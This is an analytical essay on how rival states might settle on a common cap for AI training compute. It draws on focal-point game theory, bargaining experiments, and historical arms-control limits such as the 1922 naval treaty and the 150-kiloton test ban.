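| Common cap of 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | May grow 1.7 times | May grow 12.5 times |
| Common cap of 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | New runs shrink to a sixth | May grow 1.25 times |

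Side A gains most from separate freezes, which would make its lead permanent. B would resist them even if it trusted A's figures. The agreement would allow A to do something that B may not, and B's government would find that hard to defend at home. B would also give up any chance of catching up in return for a promise that A will stop, and it would have to reveal how far behind it is.

B might still prefer separate freezes to no agreement. Blablová and Rahman expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. If A's largest run grew fivefold a year and B's threefold, A's lead would widen from 7.5 times to about 21 times in two years. Separate freezes would prevent that. But B has no reason to accept them while a common ceiling is also available, and a common ceiling is easy to think of because the same rule applies to everyone.

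Under a ceiling at A's level, B would catch up in about 15 months if its runs grew fivefold a year, while A's runs could not grow. A cap of 10^27 is easier for A to accept because its runs could grow for about four more months, and B would need about 19 months to reach the cap. Both sides end up equal under either agreement, so the higher cap mainly lets A's government say that it did not simply stop and let its rival catch up. However, it also lets both sides train larger and possibly more dangerous models.

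A cap of 10^26 FLOP may be the worst outcome for A, depending on what happens to existing models. If A may keep using the model that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, B can never train one of the same size, and A's lead is almost as secure as under separate freezes. Better algorithms would shrink that lead. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, a run of 10^26 FLOP would match A's old model after about 20 months. B would probably either insist that A retire its largest models or ask for a higher cap.

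If B's estimate of A's run is off by Epoch AI's average factor of 2.2, B might put the run anywhere from 2.7 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27. The parties would then dispute the limit under separate freezes or a ceiling at A's level, and A would have a reason to exaggerate the run's size. A cap of 10^27 stays the same however large A's run was. The parties can also agree to it without opening their companies' records, which is a considerable advantage when both sides treat those records as secret.

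### Hybrid limits

The cap of 10^27 in the example is already a compromise between a freeze and a round number. It is close to the leader's current level, and nobody has to scrap or disclose a model. But it can stay close to the frontier only for a while. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers move up a power of ten about every 17 months, so they could easily pass the proposed cap before slow negotiations end.

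American export officials tried to solve this problem with a threshold that moved. Their January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 operations or the training compute of the largest open-weight model, whichever was greater (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, reasoned that controls on weaker models would be ineffective because such models were already available from foreign sources. It also noted that no known open-weight model had yet passed 10^26 operations (BIS, 2025).

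This export rule combines a round number with a named model, though a different model can take its place. The rule would be hard to turn into a cap on training. It exempted open-weight models, so a developer could publish one above 10^26 and raise the threshold for everybody. Under a cap with the same exemption, a state could escape the limit by publishing its model. Without the exemption, no new open-weight model could lawfully exceed the cap, so the limit would never move.

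The same rule limited how many chips approved operators could install in a given country, on a schedule meant to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. In BIS's unit of processing performance, the limit rose from 633,000,000 in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. An H100 scores about 15,830 in this unit, so these limits equal almost exactly 40,000 and 320,000 H100s. Officials apparently estimated where the frontier would be, rounded the estimate in chips, and then converted it into BIS's unit, which hid the rounding.

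Early versions of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test amounts to a limit on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of about 10^25 operations in 2026 would match a run of 10^26 in 2024, so the limit in actual operations would fall by roughly one power of ten every two years.

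This kind of limit keeps the permitted level of ability roughly constant, which neither a fixed number nor a freeze on compute can do. But developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it, and rivals would argue over which tests to use, so it loses the main advantage of counting operations. The California legislature replaced this test with the requirement about training cost before passing the bill in 2024. Two rival powers are unlikely to base a prohibition on the equivalence if state legislators found it too uncertain for a law about safety precautions.

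### Whether round limits are frontier models rounded up

Drafters of a law or treaty may choose a power of ten because it is close to the training compute of a current model. The American threshold of 2023 fits this idea, since it equals GPT-4's training compute rounded up to the next power of ten. The two draft treaties of 2025 that cap training at 10^27 also fit, because the largest known run at the time was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26. The EU and PauseAI, however, chose GPT-4's figure rounded down.

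The cases that fit are also weaker evidence than they seem. The next power of ten above any model's compute is at most ten times as large, so anyone who wants a round limit slightly above the frontier will choose it, whether or not they started from a particular model.

Round limits also last longer than the models that may have inspired them. BIS kept 10^26 in January 2025 and described it as the mark of "the next generation of models". The following month, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI lists as the first model above that level. By then the figure had been in American policy for more than a year and was familiar to officials, who could reuse it.

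Delegations that rounded up from today's largest run to the next power of ten would not all reach the same number. One that relied on Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 for the largest known run would reach 10^27, while one that believed Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 would reach 10^28. If Nesov is right, a cap of 10^27 that the first delegation saw as leaving a little room for growth would forbid the second from repeating a run it had already completed.

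## Focal points when the two sides want different numbers

People who don't mind which option is chosen can follow any cue they share. When Schelling asked people to match a partner's choice of heads or tails for an equal prize, 36 of 42 chose heads, and nobody lost anything by doing so. But a state that wants a high cap may see that 10^26 FLOP is the obvious number and still refuse it, because settling there instead of at 10^27 would shrink its largest permitted training run by a factor of ten.

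### A game with two caps

Suppose State A wants a cap of 10^27 and State B wants 10^26. Each writes down one of the two without seeing the other's choice. If they match, the state that prefers that cap gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't match, there is no treaty and both get nothing.

| | B writes 10^26 | B writes 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A writes 10^26 | A gets 3, B gets 5 | Both get 0 |
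| A writes 10^27 | Both get 0 | A gets 5, B gets 3 |

Either match is a Nash equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two numbers. If A writes 10^27 with probability p, B expects 5(1 − p) from writing 10^26 and 3p from writing 10^27. These are equal when p is 5/8. By the same reasoning, B writes 10^26 with probability 5/8. The states then match 30 times in 64, or 47 per cent of the time, and each expects a payoff of about 1.9. Either state would do better by giving way, for a payoff of 3, if it were sure that the other would not.

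A focal point that both recognised would solve this problem. If both expected 10^26, B would get 5 and A would get 3, so even A would be better off than in the mixed equilibrium. But if A thinks B will write 10^26 with probability q, it expects 3q from writing 10^26 and 5(1 − q) from writing 10^27, so it should give way only if q is above 62.5 per cent. B needs only 37.5 per cent confidence that A will write 10^26. With equal prizes, both would need 50 per cent. A cue has to be stronger to persuade the side that it disadvantages, and the more unequal the prizes, the stronger it has to be. If a match gave 10 to one side and 1 to the other, the disadvantaged side would need to be 91 per cent sure.

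Each state gains 2 points if its own number becomes the focal point, so each has a reason to argue for it. B can point out that 10^26 is already in American and South Korean law. A can reply that two draft treaties set the cap at 10^27 and that developers have already passed 10^26. Both arguments are accurate, but each state knows the other is arguing for the number it prefers. If neither persuades the other, they will again choose the same number about half the time.

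Real talks rarely end after one failed guess. If the states can hold out while delay slowly reduces a deal's value, they are in what game theorists call a war of attrition. In the equilibrium where the two are evenly matched, each expects only what it would get by conceding immediately, which is 3. A coin toss on the first day would give each an average of 4, so waiting loses a quarter of the agreement's value. Schuessler, in a chapter of the collection by Schuessler and van der Rijt, warns that negotiators waste value this way because each side believes it can outlast the other, and that game theory does not identify a best moment to give in.

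### Adding a third cap

Now suppose that 10^25 is also acceptable to both, and that each power of ten is worth 2 points to either state.

| Cap (FLOP) | A gets | B gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 1 | 7 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 5 |
| 10^27 | 5 | 3 |

The payoffs from 10^26 have not changed, but it is now the middle option and the only one that neither state ranks last. Many people would call it the compromise. B therefore has a reason to propose 10^25 even if B never expects to get that limit. A can respond by proposing 10^28. With four powers of ten proposed, none is in the middle, and the states are back to arguing about 10^26 and 10^27.

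A third option can also make agreement harder. If nothing draws the states to the middle option and both choose at random in equilibrium, they match only 27 per cent of the time. The expected payoffs are then 0.7 for A and 1.5 for B, each lower than with two options.

In experiments, people tend to choose a middle option if it pays both players the same. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes a study by Jackson and Xing in which American and Indian players chose between three colours. Two colours favoured one player or the other, and the third paid both the same middling amount. The equal option was the most popular when no colour stood out. When the researchers drew attention to one of the unequal options, Indian players were more likely than Americans to choose it.

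Equality can attract people even when it costs them money. In games that Bett and colleagues ran, players could match on $7 for one and $6 for the other, or on $6 each. The unequal split gave one player more and the other no less, but 40 per cent chose the equal split.

It is unclear how far this applies to compute caps. Players can see that two sums of money are equal, but nobody can measure whether one side's gain from a treaty equals the other's. A cap of 10^26 is the midpoint only in its exponent, and either side can move the midpoint by proposing another number.

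### Experiments with unequal prizes

*Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, reports results for a version of Schelling's heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes. Matching on heads paid Player A $3 and Player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's chose heads. A randomly chosen pair, one from each group, would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when the prizes were equal.

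Given how the A players chose, a B player would earn an average of $1.45 by choosing heads and $0.82 by choosing tails. Most B players were therefore right to choose heads, even though it offered them the smaller prize.

Players matched more often when they had a stronger convention to follow. Schelling posed a game for three players, called A, B and C, who each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players chose alphabetical order, although it gave C the smallest prize. One A, one B and one C player drawn at random would all have written ABC about 55 per cent of the time, whereas players choosing at random among the six possible orders would all have matched less than 3 per cent of the time.

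Schelling's results were informal, and a later experiment was much less encouraging. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), players chose X or Y and won a prize if they matched. Most people find X the more obvious choice. The players were members of the same class, played anonymously and received real money, according to the study's *Web Appendix*. The table gives the results as reported in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*.

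| Prizes for a match | Players who chose X | Chance that two players match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make players match less often than if they had tossed coins. When the larger prize was $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did, so many pairs failed because each player chose the option that paid the other more. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more.

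Crawford and colleagues suggest that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A player who expects her partner to grab the extra ten cents lets him have it, but he may be making the same calculation about her. Isoni and Sugden (2025) also found some evidence that players sometimes decline an advantage that a cue gives them (*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*).

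Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, found that cues remained more effective when the game looked like a bargain. Two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and discs worth different amounts of money. Each player privately claimed one or more discs. If they claimed no disc in common, both kept what they had claimed. Otherwise both got nothing. In some games each player had one disc near her base, which suggested an obvious division, while in others the positions of the discs suggested no particular division. The last two columns of the table give the share of the available money that randomly matched pairs would have won.

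| Values of the two discs | Players who claimed the nearer disc | With a nearby disc each | With neutral positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Not given | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 76% and 78% | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 66% and 62% | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 66% and 52% | 37% | 35% |

Nearness helped significantly when the discs were worth 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but not when they were worth 10 and 1. The cap game's payoffs of 5 and 3 fall between the two cases in which nearness helped, in how unequal they are. If states behaved like these players, a cue as strong as nearness might raise their chance of agreement from a little under half to between 51 and 65 per cent.

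### Why the two experiments differ

In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, both players had to choose the same option, each option stated who would get more, and the letter X had no connection with either player. In the experiment by Isoni and colleagues, the players claimed different discs, and a disc's position connected it with one of them. The rule that each player gets the disc beside them resembles everyday rules about property, which people follow even when the other person's share is larger.

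The framing may not explain the whole difference, however. Nearness was already a stronger cue than the letter X when the prizes were equal, with 84 per cent success compared with 64 per cent. When one prize was a fifth larger than the other, success fell by 18 or 19 percentage points in both experiments. The players who used nearness may have done better mainly because their success rate was higher to start with.

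A common compute cap is more like the game with X and Y, because both states have to accept the same number and 10^26 is not associated with either. An agreement to freeze each side at its current level would be more like the game with discs, because each level is associated with one side. But the state that was behind might find the gap too large to accept, as players did with discs worth 10 and 1.

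Another experiment suggests that wanting different options hinders agreement more than unequal prizes do. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes a game in which both ways to match gave the same player the larger prize. Players agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different option, even when the prizes were as unequal as 17 and 4. By this reasoning, the leading state's advantage would hinder agreement less if it were the same under every cap. But the size of that advantage depends on the cap, so the two sides still want different caps.

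Players can also find it easier to coordinate when one of them stands out, rather than one of the options. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, each player preferred a different way to match, which paid that player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs settled on the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time in the basic game. This rose to 62 per cent when she moved first, although the other player could not see her move, and to 96 per cent when she could send a non-binding message about her plans. A powerful state might similarly get its number because everyone expects it to lead. But treaty talks let both sides send messages, and each of two rivals may see itself as the leader.

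### When the parties can talk

Schelling expected focal points to keep some of their influence when people could negotiate openly. In 2014, Isoni and colleagues tested this by letting players adjust their claims to the discs for 90 seconds while watching each other's claims. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that players first made sure they left no money unclaimed, then made the shares as equal as they could. The positions of the discs influenced who got the larger share, but only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. The survey concludes that, contrary to Schelling's expectation, such cues may have only a secondary effect once people can bargain openly.

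This is less damaging for compute caps than it seems, because states cannot easily tell which cap would make their gains equal. With no agreed measure of equality, they might rely more on secondary cues such as roundness. They could also disagree about what equality means. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, players divided lottery tickets for prizes of different values. They usually split the tickets equally if the player with the smaller prize didn't know what both prizes were worth. If she did know, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. Similarly, a state that was behind might accept a common cap as equal treatment until it learned how much the leader could do with its existing models.

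Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, studied bargaining in which each side has its own focal point and one side can also commit itself. Pairs of students at Pennsylvania State University played two department heads negotiating how to divide a salary budget, and they got nothing if they failed to agree. A quiz determined which player was the better performer. The budget was smaller than in earlier years, when the better performer had received 75 per cent. The better performer could cite that precedent, while the other player could argue for an equal split.

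When the pairs could only talk, for up to ten minutes, the better performer got an average of 55 per cent. When she could also end the discussion with a final offer, which the other player had to accept or reject, her average rose to 60 per cent. When she made a final offer without any discussion, it was 64 per cent. Three of the 86 pairs failed to agree.

The power to make a final offer changed how people replied to opening offers, but not how they opened. In both versions with discussion, better performers opened by asking for a little over 70 per cent, and their partners opened by offering them 46 per cent. When partners were replying to an opening offer, they conceded an average of 54 per cent if they faced a possible final offer and 45 per cent if they did not. Only 3 of the 29 better performers who had this power used it, so it seems to have worked mostly as a threat. A legislature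 that had ruled out any cap below 10^27 might give its negotiators a similar advantage.

Most pairs settled between the two focal points. If 10^26 and 10^27 replaced the equal split and the precedent, average settlements in the same proportions would range from about 1.6 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^26. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that when each side has its own power of ten, the parties may treat the two numbers as the ends of the bargaining range and settle in between, at a number such as 2 × 10^26.

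The result may not carry over fully to compute limits, because both focal points in the experiment were also claims about fairness and 10^26 is not. Bolton and Karagözoğlu expect other focal points to work the same way as long as each side finds the other's credible, but they did not test this. They also suspect that an extreme claim, such as 99 per cent, would lose its influence. If so, A would gain little by proposing 10^30 just to make 10^28 look moderate.

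### Several prominent numbers at once

Several well-known options can make it harder for people to match, even when nobody cares which one wins. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave students three names on shuffled cards and $5 if they chose the same one as a partner. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only city. When the names were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose Shanghai, and pairs matched no more often than by chance. Students could still tell which name was different, since 92 per cent of another group picked Shanghai when asked to find the odd one out. With three famous names, people apparently thought about fame and forgot to look for the unique one.

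Specialists in AI policy know 10^25 from European law, 10^26 from American law and 10^27 from draft treaties. Each new proposal that uses a different power of ten gives negotiators another familiar number to choose from, and may make agreement on any one of them less likely.

Schuessler distinguishes a focal point, which has to be unique, from a salient point, which may have competitors. He argues that talking can turn a salient point into a focal one. If one party calls a solution natural and enough others agree, everyone may come to expect it. Objections do not necessarily stop this, because the others may suspect that the objector also finds the solution natural but won't admit it. His example is a group of EU members that wanted to limit national contributions to the EU budget to 1 per cent of national income. That was the only round number in the plausible range of about 0.9 to 1.23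 per cent, and even opponents could see that it would attract support. A range of compute caps that both states would accept could easily contain two or more powers of ten, and then neither side could argue that its number was the only round one.

Much of the contest over which number is obvious may therefore take place before the formal talks. Schelling thought a negotiator's skill often lies in setting the stage. A committee dividing costs will think differently depending on whether its papers call them "dues" or "taxes" and which national statistics its staff prepare. A government that wanted a cap of 10^26 could arrange for the first working paper to list existing laws, while one that wanted 10^27 could ask for a list of the largest models.

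A party that fails to make its own number prominent can still try to obscure its rival's. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax bill of $25 without communicating, and 12 of 16 divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally. He suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can add such "noise" on purpose. In compute talks, a state that disliked 10^26 could insist on also discussing chip-hours, electricity and effective compute.

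Experiments offer little evidence on whether such tactics work. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes deliberate steering towards a favourable cue as an intriguing topic for future research. Schelling changed the information himself in the tax game, so his respondents had no reason to distrust it. A delegation that received a list of laws from its rival would probably ask why the list left out the largest models.

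### Why the spacing between powers of ten matters

Powers of ten leave negotiators few numbers to argue about, but they make each concession large. Suppose the states in the cap game could also choose 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26, and that their payoffs change evenly with the exponent. A would get 4.4 from a cap of 5 × 10^26, compared with 5 from 10^27. If A thought B would choose one of these two, it would need to be only 53 per cent sure that B would choose the lower one before accepting it, compared with 62.5 per cent when the choice was between 10^26 and 10^27. But with four options and nothing to distinguish them, the states would match only about 24 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as with two.

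In open talks, a finer set of numbers also lets both sides make concessions. If the only options are 10^26 and 10^27, choosing 10^26 gives one state everything it asked for, while the other gives up nine-tenths of the compute it wanted per training run. The first state would probably have to offer something on another issue, such as inspections or chip exports.

As Schelling argued, a large concession can still be safer than a series of small ones if it ends at an obvious stopping place. If A moves from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26, B may well press for 2 × 10^26. If A moves to 10^26, it can stop there more convincingly, though B may ask why it shouldn't go on to 10^25. Precedent would also help A hold at 10^26, because A could cite the existing laws.

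Schuessler suggests that a provisional agreement can make a concession like this easier, because the side that gives way keeps some hope of a better deal later. A state might accept a limit of 10^26 for two years even if it would refuse a permanent one.

### What these games cannot show about states

The small stakes are probably a bigger problem than the fact that most of the players were students. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that Parravano and Poulsen tripled the prizes in games like the one with X and Y. Players with equal prizes then chose the obvious option more often, but players with unequal prizes did not. Even the larger prizes were only a few dollars, so the experiment doesn't show how a government would act if it thought its security was at stake.

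Delegations also make decisions as groups. Sitzia and Zheng found that pairs deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference between the prizes was small. This is mildly encouraging for treaty talks, but both members of each pair wanted the same thing, while officials in a delegation may disagree about what their country should want.

Players in most of these experiments knew exactly what each outcome was worth to both sides, but governments do not. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) hid some or all of the discs' values from players to test whether uncertainty about who gains would make them less stubborn. Players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves claimed the nearer disc less often than those who knew all the values. If this holds for states, secrecy about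 their gains from a cap would make a focal point less effective.

The most important difference may be what happens when the parties fail to agree. Players in these games usually got nothing, whereas states without a treaty can keep training larger models, an outcome the leading state might not mind very much. Suppose State A in the two-cap game got 2 from having no treaty instead of 0. A would then have to be 75 per cent sure that B would insist on 10^26 before accepting that cap, up from 62.5 per cent. If having no treaty were worth more than 3 to A, it would refuse 10^26 however obvious the number was.

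## Which numbers rival states have agreed on before

Rival states have negotiated limits on warships, missiles and nuclear explosions, but never on compute. They may have chosen a number because it was round, matched the forces they already had, split the difference between two offers, or met a technical need, such as testing a particular warhead.

Mikhail Troitskiy, who wrote the arms control chapter in Schuessler and van der Rijt's collection, thinks that few of the numbers in arms agreements are focal points. In his view, negotiators argue mainly about principles, such as whether to make equal cuts or end with equal totals, and then agree on the numbers fairly easily. The cases below mostly support him, although roundness played a part in several.

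### Battleships in 1922

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, five naval powers limited their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The US Navy's General Board, which advised on policy, started from a power of ten. It proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 tons for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes and his delegation found these figures too high and proposed to stop building instead.

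The final totals were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to EBSCO. The first three are in the ratio 5:5:3, as were the General Board's much larger figures. Both American plans started from ships that the navies had already built or begun, which probably explains why the ratio stayed the same when the totals fell by almost half. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total but accepted 60 per cent after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

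The treaty's tonnage totals are simple numbers when counted in ships. Each capital ship was limited to 35,000 tons, so 525,000 tons is exactly 15 ships of the maximum size, 315,000 is 9 and 175,000 is 5. Aircraft carriers were limited to 27,000 tons each, so the totals allowed five carriers of the maximum size each for the United States and Britain (135,000 tons) and three for Japan (81,000 tons). The American export limits were similarly round in H100s but not in the unit in which they were published.

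### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The closest parallel to a power of ten placed just above the frontier is the same treaty's limit on cruisers. The delegations could not agree on the number or total tonnage of each navy's smaller warships, so they limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing (2018), they based this limit on Britain's Hawkins class, whose ships displaced about 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. The online encyclopaedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty* adds that Britain proposed the limit so that it could keep those ships.

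This largely confirms the common account that the limit was just above the largest cruisers afloat. However, the Hawkins ships were the largest only among modern cruisers, as several navies still had older armoured cruisers of more than 13,000 tons.

Navies then built up to the limit. The first two American cruiser classes designed under the treaty displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried 8-inch guns. According to a student history from StMU Research Scholars, "the ceiling had become the floor". Because the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, each navy had a reason to make every ship as powerful as the rules allowed. A compute cap that limited each training run but not the number of runs could likewise lead developers who would otherwise have trained smaller models to treat the cap as a target.

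The cruiser limit is weaker evidence that states favour powers of ten, because the relevant ships happened to displace just under 10,000 tons. The limit was less than 3 per cent above Britain's Hawkins class, whereas 10^26 operations was about five times the training compute of GPT-4. If the Hawkins class had displaced 11,500 tons, the delegations would surely have chosen something like 12,000 tons rather than 100,000. The limits of 27,000 and 35,000 tons for larger ships also suggest that nobody was looking for powers of ten.

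The delegations also had to decide how to weigh a ship. The treaty text published by San Diego State University defines a ton as 2,240 pounds, which makes the cruiser limit 10,160 metric tons. Ships were to be weighed fully equipped for sea, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The treaty also limited the guns on carriers, to prevent anyone from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier. Counting rules would serve the same purpose for compute limits.

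### Freezes and equal totals

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze part of their nuclear forces under SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They promised not to start building more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. The text gave no total, but by American estimates the freeze left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. A protocol set maximums for launchers on submarines, at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

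The freeze shows that rivals can accept unequal limits based on what they already have. But the United States, which had fewer launchers, had more bombers and a lead in missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets (MIRVs). The freeze was also due to last only five years. A state behind in compute might have no comparable advantage elsewhere to make up for a lower limit.

Another freeze, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, allowed only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. That date had passed by the time negotiators finished the treaty, so no other state could qualify by hurrying to test.

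SALT I set unequal totals, but Congress asked for equal limits in any future treaty, and American officials ordered a proposal based on equal totals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Verification Panel*. In mid-1974 the United States nevertheless suggested limits of 1,150 missiles with MIRVs for itself and 750 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called this unrealistic and insisted on equality, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

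That November, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and that up to 1,320 of the launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs. The principle of equality explains why both sides got the same limits, but not why the limits were 2,400 and 1,320. The 2,400 is at least a multiple of 100, but the 1,320 looks arbitrary. It is exactly 55 per cent of 2,400, though that could easily be a coincidence, since one in twelve multiples of ten is also a multiple of 120, which is 5 per cent of 2,400.

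States that agree on equality must still decide what to make equal. Jonas Brown and I. William Zartman, in their chapter of the collection by Schuessler and van der Rijt, note that the two superpowers accepted the principle easily but struggled over whether to apply it to the number of missiles, the types of missile or the sites for missile defence. Two states negotiating over AI could likewise agree to equal limits and then disagree about whether those limits should apply to each state's largest training run or its total compute.

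In the 1980s the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union, which had deployed first, offered to stop at the number it had if NATO cancelled its own deployments, but NATO wanted to return to the position before the Soviet missiles arrived. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate the whole class, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles than the United States. Troitskiy considers zero one of the most powerful focal points in arms control. It is little help in setting a compute cap, because a cap of zero would forbid all training.

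### Why 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the best-documented case of two rivals having to choose a number. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The delegations in Moscow finished the text within weeks but left the figure blank for Nixon and Brezhnev, who were to choose it at their summit.

The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, one of the negotiators, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet weapons agencies wanted a sliding scale that would allow one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The delegation dropped the idea because it would have required complicated monitoring and the Americans would not discuss specific figures. Timerbaev then expected the leaders to choose a single number, such as 100, 200 or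 300 kilotons.

American officials considered a wide range of figures:

- General Ernest Graves, who worked on the treaty from the weapons side, recalled an early proposal of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories concluded that this would make it hard to improve their designs.
- In March 1974, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, discussed a high limit of about 140 kilotons. They warned that it would be "an international laughing matter" without a commitment to lower it later.
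- In June, Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set an American minimum of 100 kilotons.
- Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls that the delegation expected a figure between 100 and 200 kilotons, though some members wanted more. Ifft was the deputy to the chief American negotiator.

William Hyland, an American official at the summit, gave Timerbaev a more colourful account ten years later. In this version, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought that too high, and Kissinger and Gromyko agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided 200 was also a little high and had Nixon propose 150. Brezhnev accepted while Gromyko was still arguing for 200, and told Gromyko to sit down and listen.

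The American record of the summit, another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, is less dramatic. Kissinger reported that the United States had proposed 150 kilotons that morning. Brezhnev complained that the Americans would not accept a complete ban, then agreed to 150, calling it "a big concession on our part". At that point, Gromyko only supplied the word "kilotons". Hyland may have been describing an earlier conversation, or may have embellished the story.

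Technical needs explain the rough size of the limit, but not why the leaders chose 150 rather than 130 or 175. Weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing fairly large devices, while very large tests had become unnecessary and unpopular. Ifft mentions that American tests were already shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

The 150-kiloton limit may have been a compromise, since 150 is halfway between 100 and 200. If so, the compromise was mostly within the American government, because both of those figures were American. The limit may instead have been converted from seismic magnitude and rounded. In June 1974 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a limit at magnitude 5.8, according to Nonproarchive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023). Extending the hard-rock figures in the March memorandum gives roughly 150 to 160 kilotons for that magnitude.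 Both explanations fit, but no participant's account confirms either.

The leaders chose a limit of 150 kilotons rather than 100, the available power of ten. A limit of 100 would have met the American minimum, and Brezhnev had just argued for banning all tests. The lower limit was also a rounder number and would have been easier to defend in public as a step towards a complete ban. But the weapons designers' wish for larger tests evidently mattered more.

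After the leaders chose 150 kilotons, negotiators used the number again. The companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, set the same limit for a single explosion and ten times as much, 1,500 kilotons, for a group. Unlike the precedents that interested Schelling, this one was logically relevant. Nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so a higher limit for single peaceful explosions would have created a loophole.

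### Measuring yields and forgiving small breaches

A country monitoring the 150-kiloton limit from abroad had to estimate an explosion's yield from seismic waves, and the estimate depended heavily on the rock at the test site. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt estimated that a seismic magnitude of 4.5 could mean 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. A limit on magnitude would have been easier to check, but it would have allowed larger explosions in soft rock than in hard rock. The two governments set the limit in kilotons and agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests so that each could interpret the other's seismic signals.

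They did not exchange the data for years, because the exchange was due on ratification and the United States did not ratify. American critics soon accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Scientists could not settle the matter, because the same seismic readings were consistent with yields above and below 150 kilotons. British seismologists produced lower estimates than their American colleagues because they better accounted for the hard rock at the Soviet site. According to Ifft, experts eventually accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

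Because even the people conducting a test could not predict its yield exactly, the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although they would be grounds for consultation. Kissinger's June memorandum had already authorised up to two a year. The allowance covered honest mistakes, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected Soviet testers to go right up to the limit while Americans stayed safely below it.

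Developers can count operations much more precisely than weapons designers could predict a test's yield, so a compute treaty would need less allowance for accidental breaches. But a rival estimating compute from the outside, using Epoch AI's method based on benchmark scores, could easily mistake a lawful run for a breach, as American critics may have done with Soviet nuclear tests.

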